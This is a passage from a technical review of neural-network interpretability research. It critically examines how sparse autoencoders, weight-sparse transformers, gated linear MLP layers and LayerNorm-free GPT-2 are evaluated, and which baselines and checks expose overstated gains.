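Elhage and colleagues' small network, which learned to arrange five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, shows how this can work. If one feature is active at strength 3, the activations have a component of 3 along that feature's arrow, 0.93 along each of the two neighbouring arrows and −2.43 along each of the two far ones. If the encoder multiplies each component by 1.5 and subtracts 1.5, ReLU leaves 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the decoder recovers the activations exactly by multiplying the first arrow by 3. At strength 1, the same encoder outputs only zeros, so it misses the feature.

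Newer designs control the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input, BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Matryoshka autoencoders nest smaller sets of latents inside larger ones.

Because no list of true features exists for a real model, researchers judge the latents mainly by four proxy measures:

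- Explained variance is the share of the variation in x that x̂ reproduces, from 0 for a constant guess to 1 for a perfect copy.
- Automated labelling uses one language model to describe a latent from the texts on which it fires most, and a second to predict from the description whether it fires on other texts.
- Sparse probing measures how well one latent, or a few, can tell whether a text has some property, such as positive sentiment.
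- Causal editing copies latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French.

### Good labels for untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on networks with random weights, as earlier work had done with saliency maps. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, and made several versions of each. In one, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original. In another, they randomised everything except the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token. A third was the model before training. As a control, they gave the trained model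 a new random vector for every token, so a repeated token had a different vector each time.

They trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents on each version and sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model described each latent, then saw texts with certain words marked and judged whether the latent fired on those words. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the control scored near chance. The randomised versions did relatively badly only in small models. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who found in 2023 that labelling scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The missing baseline therefore mattered most for the larger models.

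Heap and colleagues offered two hypotheses. The first is that language is already sparse, because any given word or idea appears in few texts, and that a random network preserves this sparsity. If the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list and D holds the feature directions, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change but z does not, so an autoencoder can still look for it. The second hypothesis is that random networks create or strengthen sparse structure themselves. When Heap and colleagues passed structureless random vectors or ordinary word vectors through a small untrained network, autoencoders could describe the output with less activity for the same explained variance. They did not settle which effect matters more in transformers.

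The labels also described different kinds of latent in trained and randomised models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. A latent that fires only on "apple" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In randomised models it was usually lower and did not show this rise. A label such as "fires on the word *apple*" can be correct and easily score well even for a random network, because the same word always enters the network as the same vector.

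This shows that an average labelling score cannot separate what training put into a network from what was already in the text. It does not show that autoencoders on trained models find nothing of interest, and Heap and colleagues expressly did not claim that. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relayed replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers, who accepted the results but thought that the labelling procedure partly explained them. The commenter was also unsurprised that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to know how the model works.

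### A test with 3,200 known features

The other way to check an autoencoder is to build activations from features chosen in advance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and generated activations in which about 20 were active at a time. They trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching numbers that are unknown for a real model. They then checked how closely the best-matching latent's direction aligned with each true one.

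In the easier version, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, so they were recoverable. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none, although their explained variance was about 0.67. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

In the more realistic version, some features were active on 6 per cent of inputs and others on about 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

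With feature frequencies spread as they were in this set-up, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all activity, and the most common 43 per cent for nearly 99 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore explain much of the variance without recovering most of the features. The missed features need not be very rare. An autoencoder that recovered exactly the most common 9 per cent would miss features active on as many as one input in 40.

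Korznikov and colleagues acknowledged that their features were independent of each other, unlike those of a real network. They also tried a benchmark with correlated features, where TopK again came closest to the true directions. The average similarity between a true feature and its best match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others, with 20 active latents each.

They doubted that TopK's advantage carries over to language models, because partly random versions of TopK did about as well as the full version there too. That inference is weak because the comparison on language models used the four proxy measures, which they argue cannot show whether an autoencoder has found the features.

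### Freezing half of the autoencoder

For the test on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues mainly used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with 2,304 activations at each position. Their autoencoders had 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. The encoder still learns when each latent fires.
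- The frozen encoder has random weights that decide what each latent responds to. The thresholds and the directions still learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets each one move, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at 0.8 or more. The encoder learns freely.

According to the abstract, the baselines matched fully trained autoencoders on labelling (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The results for the BatchTopK design show that these numbers come from more than one baseline.

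| Version | Explained variance | Labelling | Probing with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | not stated | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing figure is for the soft-frozen decoder, which matches the trained autoencoders on editing but is clearly behind them on probing. The probing figure is for the strictly frozen decoder, which comes close on probing but is far behind on editing. The main text gives the soft-frozen decoder 0.88 on labelling and does not link the abstract's 0.87 to any version.

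Korznikov and colleagues drew the directions of the frozen decoder in this table at random, but from a distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's activations, so they were more likely to point where the activations vary most. With directions drawn uniformly, explained variance fell to 0.43 and the probing score to 0.67.

They also tested the differences statistically, using three training runs of each version. Each score had 30 comparisons, covering two autoencoder designs, five frozen versions and three layers (two in Gemma and one in Llama-3-8B). The fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing, so "match" is too strong a word for most of these results. In the remaining comparisons, three runs are too few to show that the versions are equally good.

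### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

A soft-frozen direction begins as a random vector r. The cosine of 37 degrees is 0.8, so training may turn the direction by up to 37 degrees. If it turns straight towards a feature f at right angles to r, it becomes

0.8r + 0.6f.

Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2,304, or 0.02. The best match for f among 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09. A component of 0.6 makes up 36 per cent of the direction's squared length and is far larger than chance would produce, so the soft-frozen decoder is a restricted learned decoder, not a random one.

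Korznikov and colleagues instead concluded that the soft-frozen version must work by combining nearly fixed random directions through "vanishingly small adjustments", because they calculated that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within 37 degrees of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation does show that no latent can point all the way to such a feature, but a latent can be useful without doing so. A latent with a component of 0.6 along a feature moves the activations along that feature whenever it fires, and the random remainder probably has little effect on the later layers because it barely overlaps with any direction they use.

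Their reason for choosing 0.8 supports the same conclusion. They found that an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder had already reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5 per cent of training, when most of its directions had hardly turned. By the end of training it had reached 0.86. An autoencoder with a soft-frozen decoder, which has an explained variance of 0.79, may therefore be closer to an ordinary autoencoder stopped early than to a random one.

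Korznikov and colleagues also repeated the experiment with tighter limits on decoder movement. The table shows those results for BatchTopK next to the results for a strictly frozen decoder with uniformly random directions, which is the same experiment with no movement allowed.

| Largest turn allowed | Component it can gain along a feature | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing |
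|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | no limit | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 37 degrees | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 26 degrees | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 18 degrees | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| None | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

They took the stable probing and editing scores in the first four rows as a sign that these scores are insensitive to what the directions have learned. But in the last row, the editing score drops from 0.68 to 0.56 when the final 18 degrees of rotation are removed. Learned directions do matter to editing, and a small turn provides most of the benefit. Probing behaves as they describe, scoring no better when the directions can turn 37 degrees than when they can't turn at all. This makes sense because a probe depends only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines.

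The strictly frozen versions still train the other half of the autoencoder. With the decoder frozen, the encoder has about 170 million trained weights, and it can learn to fire each latent on a recognisable kind of text whatever the latent's direction. Labels depend entirely on when a latent fires, so freezing the decoder hardly tests them. Freezing the encoder tests them better, and it made the labels worse. If only 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, their average cannot have been higher than 0.79, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. Even so, a random encoder with learned thresholds produced some well-labelled latents, which is a useful warning about relying on hand-picked examples. Korznikov and colleagues' examples from the frozen encoder and the soft-frozen decoder include latents that respond to measurements and quantities or to expressions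 of kindness.

The editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing should score about 0.5. Above that baseline, the strictly frozen decoder in layer 12 gains about a quarter as much as the fully trained autoencoder. In Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, even fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen version in Llama failed altogether, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, and still scored 0.485 on editing. Close scores in those two layers therefore don't show whether random directions are as good as learned ones.

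An earlier version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that autoencoders in their current state "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The current version drops that sentence and calls the findings a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on autoencoders. The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. Korznikov and colleagues now recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design, using several training runs, and examining the gap between the design and the baselines on each score separately.

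### Can the benchmarks rank autoencoders at all?

If a score barely differs between good and bad autoencoders, a frozen baseline will match a trained one mostly because of the score itself. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the scores in SAEBench, the standard collection of autoencoder benchmarks, which Chanin had helped to build.

He first ran each benchmark five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart the scores from two single runs must be for the difference to be reliable.

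| Benchmark | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated labelling | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents that matter most to a classifier for one category, such as a profession, and checks whether classifiers for other categories still work. At 50 latents, a difference between scores must be nearly as large as the score itself to be reliable.

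Korznikov and colleagues used the five-dataset version of probing on the same layer of the same model. Their gap of 0.029 between the frozen decoder and the fully trained autoencoder is smaller than 0.035, the smallest difference that a single pair of runs could detect. Averaging three runs lowers that threshold, but scores also vary between separately trained autoencoders, and their own test did not find the gap significant. The close result on probing may therefore partly reflect a noisy benchmark. The soft-frozen decoder's gap of 0.062 is large enough to detect.

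Chanin also found that scores on two benchmarks, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, got worse as the autoencoders trained when he allowed 500 latents to be deleted. This would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better. Spurious correlation removal trains a deliberately biased classifier (for example, one that has only seen male doctors) and measures how much of the bias disappears after the latents for the irrelevant attribute are deleted. He then trained four slightly different Matryoshka autoencoders three times each. He could confidently distinguish differences between the variants from training noise on only 7 of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction. On several benchmarks, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

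The most informative check also used artificial activations, with 16,384 known features arranged partly in hierarchies. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders and compared their scores on each benchmark with how well their latents' directions matched the true ones. Accuracy from probing with one latent correlated fairly well with the match (0.70) on tasks about single features that the autoencoders had room to learn. With 16 latents, accuracy exceeded 0.99 for almost every autoencoder, although their average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Because even mediocre autoencoders score almost perfectly, probing with 16 latents cannot show that one of them is better than a baseline.

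Spurious correlation removal did much worse. At its usual setting, an ideal autoencoder built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents deleted, the score had a correlation of −0.64 with how well an autoencoder matched the true directions. Chanin recommended abandoning both deletion benchmarks. He could not run this check on labelling, which needs real text, or on causal editing, which needs a real language model. It therefore remains untested how these two scores, on which the soft-frozen decoder came closest to the fully trained autoencoder, relate to the true features. He also used only Gemma-2-2B for the training experiments, and a benchmark that works on artificial data may still fail on a language model.

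His best benchmark was the 113-dataset version of probing. He credited its quality to having more datasets and fitting the probes more carefully. Nobody has yet published the frozen baselines' scores on it.

### Features that change between runs and between wordings

If autoencoders recovered a model's features, training one twice on the same data should produce mostly the same latents. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that only about 30 per cent of latents recurred when they retrained an autoencoder from a different random start. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the agreement between training runs with the agreement between random sets of directions. When training data and computing power were limited, the similarity between runs stayed within 1.5 per cent of the random level, even after reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving.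 The result covers only these conditions, but many researchers train their own autoencoders under them.

A latent can also be stable between runs and still stop firing when the wording changes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, a small older language model, and varied the total number of latents and how many could be active at once. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 lowered the average rate for rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497. Changing the total number of latents made almost no difference.

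Reconstruction improved over the same range, so a developer who chose by reconstruction would have picked the less reliable autoencoder. Huang and colleagues traced the problem to the cutoff in TopK. As the autoencoder keeps more latents, the last few it keeps have scores very close to those of the latents it discards, and a small change in wording reorders them. With 128 active latents and the widest autoencoder, the gap in scores at the cutoff was under 0.01 for 54 per cent of the test examples. An extra training term that kept a text's active latents scoring above the closest inactive ones on the paraphrase raised the rate for rare latents by 8.8 percentage points, with little loss of reconstruction. Huang and colleagues noted that some of these failures may be legitimate, since a rare latent may represent a particular word that the paraphrase replaces.

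Practical tasks can test latents without a list of true features. Chanin describes two such comparisons from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on latents did worse than plain logistic regression, even when data were scarce or labels unreliable. Wu and colleagues found, in the AxBench benchmark, that steering a model's output with latents worked less well than prompting it. According to the Stanford page *Methodological disaster zone*, a published reply to the second finding claims in its title that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Because steering depends on a latent's direction, it is one of the few tasks on which a strictly frozen decoder should fail.

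## Do constraints on the whole network keep their gains?

SoLU changed one step inside each MLP layer, and the layer norm added after that step could enlarge the features that SoLU had shrunk. Constraining every part of a network should leave fewer places for uninterpretable computation. Weight-sparse transformers come closest to this. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which almost every weight is zero.

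### Keeping most weights at zero

The layers of a transformer read from and write to a shared list of numbers, called channels. In an ordinary model with 2,048 channels, each neuron has an incoming weight from every channel, so anyone tracing what drives it has 2,048 sources to consider. After each training step, Gao and colleagues keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with all the weights and tighten the limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The limit covers attention, MLP layers, biases and token embeddings. A milder limit allows only a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

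Gao and colleagues added one component that the limit does not cover, a full table that raises or lowers the score of each possible next token according to the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It does some of the work that the sparse part would otherwise do, but it is not hard to interpret, because each entry concerns a single pair of tokens.

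The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do the task alone. It froze everything else at its average activation and stopped when the loss reached 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. The surviving parts form the circuit for the task, and interpretability was measured by counting the non-zero weights that connect them. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the limit) that predicted text equally well.

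The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects which kind it is, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string. In another circuit, the model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the average until the model treats a nested list as flat. The full, unpruned model made that mistake, as did dense models of similar ability, and a correct prediction like this about new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than a small circuit.

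Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. Making a model sparser at a fixed size also makes it worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights predicts text better and is easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues could not get past tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. They thought such models were unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They suggest instead training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small translating layers between them. In two trials, changing one channel of the sparse model moved the dense model's answer in the expected direction, though less sharply in the second.

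### Small circuits that the full model does not use

Gao and colleagues checked that deleting a circuit from the full model ruined the model's performance on the task. They also acknowledged that circuit size is only a proxy and that freezing the parts outside the circuit at their average values is a weak test of faithfulness. A stricter test would let those parts take any value they have on ordinary text, and in early trials this was much harder for their circuits to pass.

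Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple English stories and found that the size advantage mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

He then gave the pruning program a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a phrase with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. The program found a circuit of about 30 parts that was more than 95 per cent accurate. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed only about 10 parts for a similar loss. That difference is somewhat reassuring, but a small and accurate circuit evidently need not reflect anything the model does.

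Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should match the first name, here "him". In the pruning examples the two people always had different genders, so matching the first name gave the same answer as avoiding the pronoun that fits the second. These two rules give different answers when both people are men. On such same-gender sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it cannot have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, so they had implemented the second rule, which the model did not use.

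Individual parts also behaved differently after pruning. One attention head attended strongly to the name in the full model, but in the pruned circuit it spread its attention evenly and got the name's gender by other means. Normalisation contributed to the problem because pruning shrinks the activations and the final layer norm enlarges what is left, so a few weak signals can decide the answer. When Drori fixed the layer norm's scale at its value in the full model, the circuits grew much larger.

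Drori blamed the pruning, not the sparse training. He replaced deleted activations with zero instead of their average because he found that this gave smaller circuits, so his criticism applies only indirectly to the original circuits. He later thought averages might have been more faithful. But the 16-fold figure compares circuits found by a method that can produce unfaithful ones, and he left open whether the gap would remain with a better method.

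### Describing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights without pruning the model. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write up to 100 short programs that might describe those places. In Gao and colleagues' model, for example, zeroing one weight changed predictions at the words "import" and "from".

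To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied, and then removed it only where the description applied. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only at "import" and "from" reduces the increase to 0.0001, the description recovers 90 per cent of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else instead leaves an increase of 0.00095, the other places account for 5 per cent. A description passed if it recovered at least 75 per cent of the effect, the other places accounted for at most 25 per cent, and it applied to no more than half of the text.

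The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight passes only if its average score over ten new text samples was reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
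| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models share an architecture, so they are the fairest pair to compare. The sparse model's rate was 1.6 times the dense model's on the text used to write the descriptions, and 6.4 times on the strictest test. All the rates fell, but the advantage of sparsity grew, which is unusual among the gains that researchers have re-examined. The four models also ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the descriptions, although the rates moved by up to 30 points.

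Much of the benefit comes from having fewer weights to explain. About 98 per cent of the weights in Drori's sparse model are zero, so roughly 200 of every 10,000 possible weights are in use. About 19 of those have a reliable description, leaving 181 unexplained. The dense model has about 150 describable weights per 10,000, leaving 9,850 unexplained. However, models with the same architecture can differ in ability, and sparsity at a fixed size usually makes predictions worse, so part of this gain may come with a loss of ability.

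Even in the better sparse model, 85 per cent of the non-zero weights failed the strictest test. Some may have failed because the programs could use only nearby tokens and could not express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". A description that passes the test shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

### The right baseline for ordinary neurons

An interpretability gain also depends on how well researchers interpret the ordinary model. Arora and colleagues found that ordinary neurons describe a computation about as sparsely as autoencoder features do. They traced the earlier impression that neurons do so less sparsely to two choices in previous work.

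Arora and colleagues changed both which values count as neurons and how the neurons are ranked. Each neuron in an MLP layer has an activation, and an output matrix then mixes all the activations into the shared channels. Earlier comparisons had treated the mixed outputs as neurons. Using the activations instead made circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, about 100 times smaller. To rank neurons, the usual method estimates each one's influence from several gradients taken between two inputs. Arora and colleagues used a single gradient that treats attention weights, normalisation and activation functions as fixed at their current values. With both changes, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and removing those neurons destroyed it.

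Most of the autoencoders' apparent advantage in circuit size therefore came from a weak baseline. This does not make single neurons easier to label.

Correcting the baseline does not invalidate the 16-fold figure for weight-sparse models, because Gao and colleagues had already counted neuron activations in the dense model. But a better circuit search might still shrink the dense model's circuits more than the sparse model's.

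Arora and colleagues' circuits may share the weakness that Drori found, because Arora and colleagues also replaced everything outside the circuit with its average. A commenter on Drori's post, who works on a related method, pointed out that someone choosing which of many parts to delete can pick deletions whose errors cancel. The commenter suspected the same problem in recent work on neurons but had not checked. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by estimated influence rather than by searching directly for a low loss, which should make such cancellation less likely. Deleting random subsets of the neurons outside the circuit, as the commenter recommended, would be a stricter test.

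### Linear neurons behind a gate

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, constrained every MLP layer but left attention unchanged. His layer, called sgatlin, contains a very large pool of neurons with no activation function. For each token, a gating network picks eight of them, and the layer's output is

g₁(a₁ · z)b₁ + … + g₈(a₈ · z)b₈,

where z is the layer's input, aᵢ holds neuron i's incoming weights, bᵢ its outgoing weights, and gᵢ is the gate's score for that neuron. The full layer runs several such groups in parallel and adds the results. Once the gate has chosen, the layer only multiplies and adds.

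For a million neurons, the gate compresses the input to 128 numbers and computes two lists of 1,000 scores. Each neuron corresponds to one pair of scores, one from each list, so the gate can rank all the neurons without scoring each one separately.

This constraint did not make the models less capable. Schug trained models of up to 4 billion parameters and gave each design the same number of arithmetic operations. Sgatlin predicted text better than ordinary MLP layers and was competitive with mixture-of-experts layers, which use a few of many subnetworks for each token. Adding a ReLU to the neurons made a 1.2-billion-parameter model worse, raising its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between) from 18.2 to 21.1. However, current processors run dense layers faster for the same number of operations.

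The evidence for interpretability comes from a much smaller model, with four layers, trained on simple children's stories. Schug compared tokens by which neurons the gate had selected for them. Names formed one cluster, and pronouns formed others nearby. The selections for "dog" resembled those for other animals, but the selections for "wore" had no close or meaningful match.

He also tested whether the gate's choices affect what the model recalls. For prompts such as "The turtle was", which the stories usually continue with "slow", he inserted the gate scores from a prompt about a different noun. On a scale where 0 means no change in the output and 1 means as large a shift as changing the whole prompt would cause, the effects were moderate. They were stronger at the noun than at the last word, and largest when he replaced the scores in all four layers. The gate therefore carries some of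 the knowledge, and the rest may lie in other parts, such as the token vectors.

Much of the difficulty of interpreting the network is now in the gate, which selects the active neurons. A ReLU network is also linear once its active neurons are known, so the hard part in both cases is explaining the selection. In sgatlin, a neuron is active because its scores are higher than those of a huge number of competing neurons, and the scores come from dense matrices applied to a compressed input. Schug's analysis shows which tokens lead to similar selections, but not how the gate makes them. Interpretation is still somewhat easier, because a person has only a few neurons per group to examine for each token.

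The study's main text also lacks an interpretability baseline. Activations in an ordinary or untrained model might also cluster by word, just as autoencoders trained on random transformers received good labels. As of October 2026, no stricter test of sgatlin by other researchers was known.

### GPT-2 without layer norm

Layer norm makes it harder to work out what any one component contributes, because it divides every entry by the size of the whole vector. Suppose an attention head writes (3, 0) and the rest of the model writes (0, 4). The sum has length 5, and dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). Without the head, the result is (0, 1), so the head lowered the second number by 0.2 although it wrote nothing there. The usual shortcut, direct logit attribution, misses this drop because it keeps the divisor at 5 and gives the head's contribution as (0.6, 0).

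Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed layer norm's varying divisor from GPT-2, a family of older OpenAI language models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the divisor in one layer norm with a fixed number, trained the model briefly until it recovered, and moved on to the next. When they replaced all the divisors at once, the model did not recover. They also added a training term that kept activation sizes similar across tokens.

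On a filtered collection of varied text, the final models' loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's, which raises perplexity by about 3 to 10 per cent. Longer training did not close the gap. The largest model also had such high loss on a few sequences with unusual characters that its average loss on the unfiltered text rose from 2.4 to 130.

In the smallest model, removing layer norm cut the error of direct logit attribution from 49 per cent to zero. This gain is secure, because the method is exact without layer norm's changing divisor, but it is narrow. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, did not improve, although researchers had blamed layer norm for its errors. The attention and MLP layers remain dense, and Baroni and colleagues warned that the altered models' internals are similar but not identical to those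 of the originals. No later test of these models by other researchers was known as of October 2026.

The layer norms removed were GPT-2's standard ones, not the extra one that Anthropic's team placed after SoLU. GPT-2 has no suppressed features for a layer norm to recover, so the result doesn't show that removing the extra layer norm from a SoLU model would hurt performance as little.

### What stays unreadable in a one-layer model

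In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a simple Anthropic transformer with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and no layer norm. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates the layer's computation using a few active features at a time. They then calculated how strongly each token, position and feature affects each feature and output.

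These connections pass through only 256 shared channels, so they cannot all be set independently. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Turner and colleagues call this an interference weight, a useless or harmful connection that exists because many connections share few channels. In ordinary use, other parts of the network outweigh it. Treating the largest connections as the model's knowledge would therefore lead to a false conclusion.

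They scored each connection by how much it changes the model's predictions. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. But writing out every connection had turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights, so the remaining 15 per cent is still about 50 million weights. Keeping only 1 per cent, about as many weights as the model originally had parameters, hurt performance badly.

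The score also failed to separate helpful connections, whose removal made predictions worse, from harmful ones. The most effective connections were nearly all helpful, but the middle of the range contained a mix of both. In a random sample, nearly half helped on average. The sample suggests that 2.4 per cent of the connections provide 90 per cent of the total help. That is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the size of the original model, and removing all the other connections together might do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

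Turner and colleagues concluded that the model remains dense when described by its tokens and features, and that a better score would probably not change this. They hoped for a better set of units, such as groups of tokens that share a language or part of speech. Some of their transcoder's features were polysemantic, which may explain part of the density. Polysemantic features cannot explain the connection between "IN" and "utions", which links two tokens directly and involves no learned feature.

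## What do the failures have in common, and which checks expose them?

The table compares the five cases and adds weight-sparse transformers, which other researchers have tested more than any other design that constrains the whole network. The figures measure different things in different rows, so they cannot be used to rank the cases.

| Case | Claimed gain and its measure | Check that changed the picture | Figure before and after | What survived | Patterns |
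|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Weights show which words mattered; people judged heat maps by eye | Comparison with gradients, and with equal weights | Agreement (τ) on film reviews 0.65 when the encoder keeps words separate, 0.37 when it mixes them; F1 on one task 0.942 with learned weights, 0.934 with equal ones | A guide better than chance, and a good one when the encoder does not mix words | Displaced complexity, missing baseline |
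| Concept bottleneck models | The label depends only on named concepts; accuracy near an ordinary network's | Limiting how much of the photograph each score can see | Species accuracy from the scores 72%, then 43% | Corrections help in suitably trained models | All three |
| Prototype networks | Matched image parts look alike to people; worked examples | Replacing stored pieces of birds with pieces of cars | Accuracy 86.1%, then 83.6% | A readable final sum; some bad prototypes that people can spot and delete | Displaced complexity, proxy mismatch |
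| Softmax linear units | More neurons with one meaning; share that blinded raters could label | A larger model, and activations after the layer norm | Gain of about 25 points up to 40 layers, 9 points at 64 | Many readable neurons in early layers | Displaced complexity, proxy mismatch |
| Sparse autoencoders | Latents are the model's features; labelling, probing, editing, explained variance | Partly random autoencoders, and activations built from known features | Labelling 0.90 fully trained, 0.87 partly random; 71% of variance explained, but 7–9% of features recovered by three of four designs | Learned directions matter for editing | Proxy mismatch, missing baseline |
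| Weight-sparse transformers | Circuits about 16 times smaller | New text samples for descriptions of single weights | Weights described 21.4%, then 9.6% (dense model 13.2%, then 1.5%) | The lead over a dense model, which grew | Proxy mismatch |

### Telling the patterns apart

Displaced complexity is a property of the network, and fixing it means redesigning the network. Proxy mismatch is a property of the measure, and the remedy is to use a different one. A missing baseline is a gap in the experiment that can be filled by adding a comparison.

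The table counts displaced complexity wherever unreadable work happens outside the readable part. In the strict sense, complexity is displaced only if some other part of the network does more unreadable work than it would in an ordinary network. The evidence for this is strongest for concept models, whose scores or side channels carry information about the label that the named concepts lack, and it is circumstantial for SoLU. A prototype network's backbone and a recurrent encoder are about as opaque as they would be in any network, so these designs mostly left the difficult work where it was and added a readable step on top. Adding a step doesn't make the rest of the network harder to read, but moving work may.

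Proxy mismatch does not explain every row. It does explain the labelling scores for autoencoders. If an untrained network contains nothing to understand but matches a trained one on some score, the score does not track understanding, and the mismatch went unnoticed because the baseline was missing. Attention is different because F1 is a sound measure of accuracy, and the models with equal weights showed only that some tasks did not need learned attention. The SoLU experiment had the opposite problem. Its raters had an ordinary model as a baseline, but they judged both models by their strongest activations.

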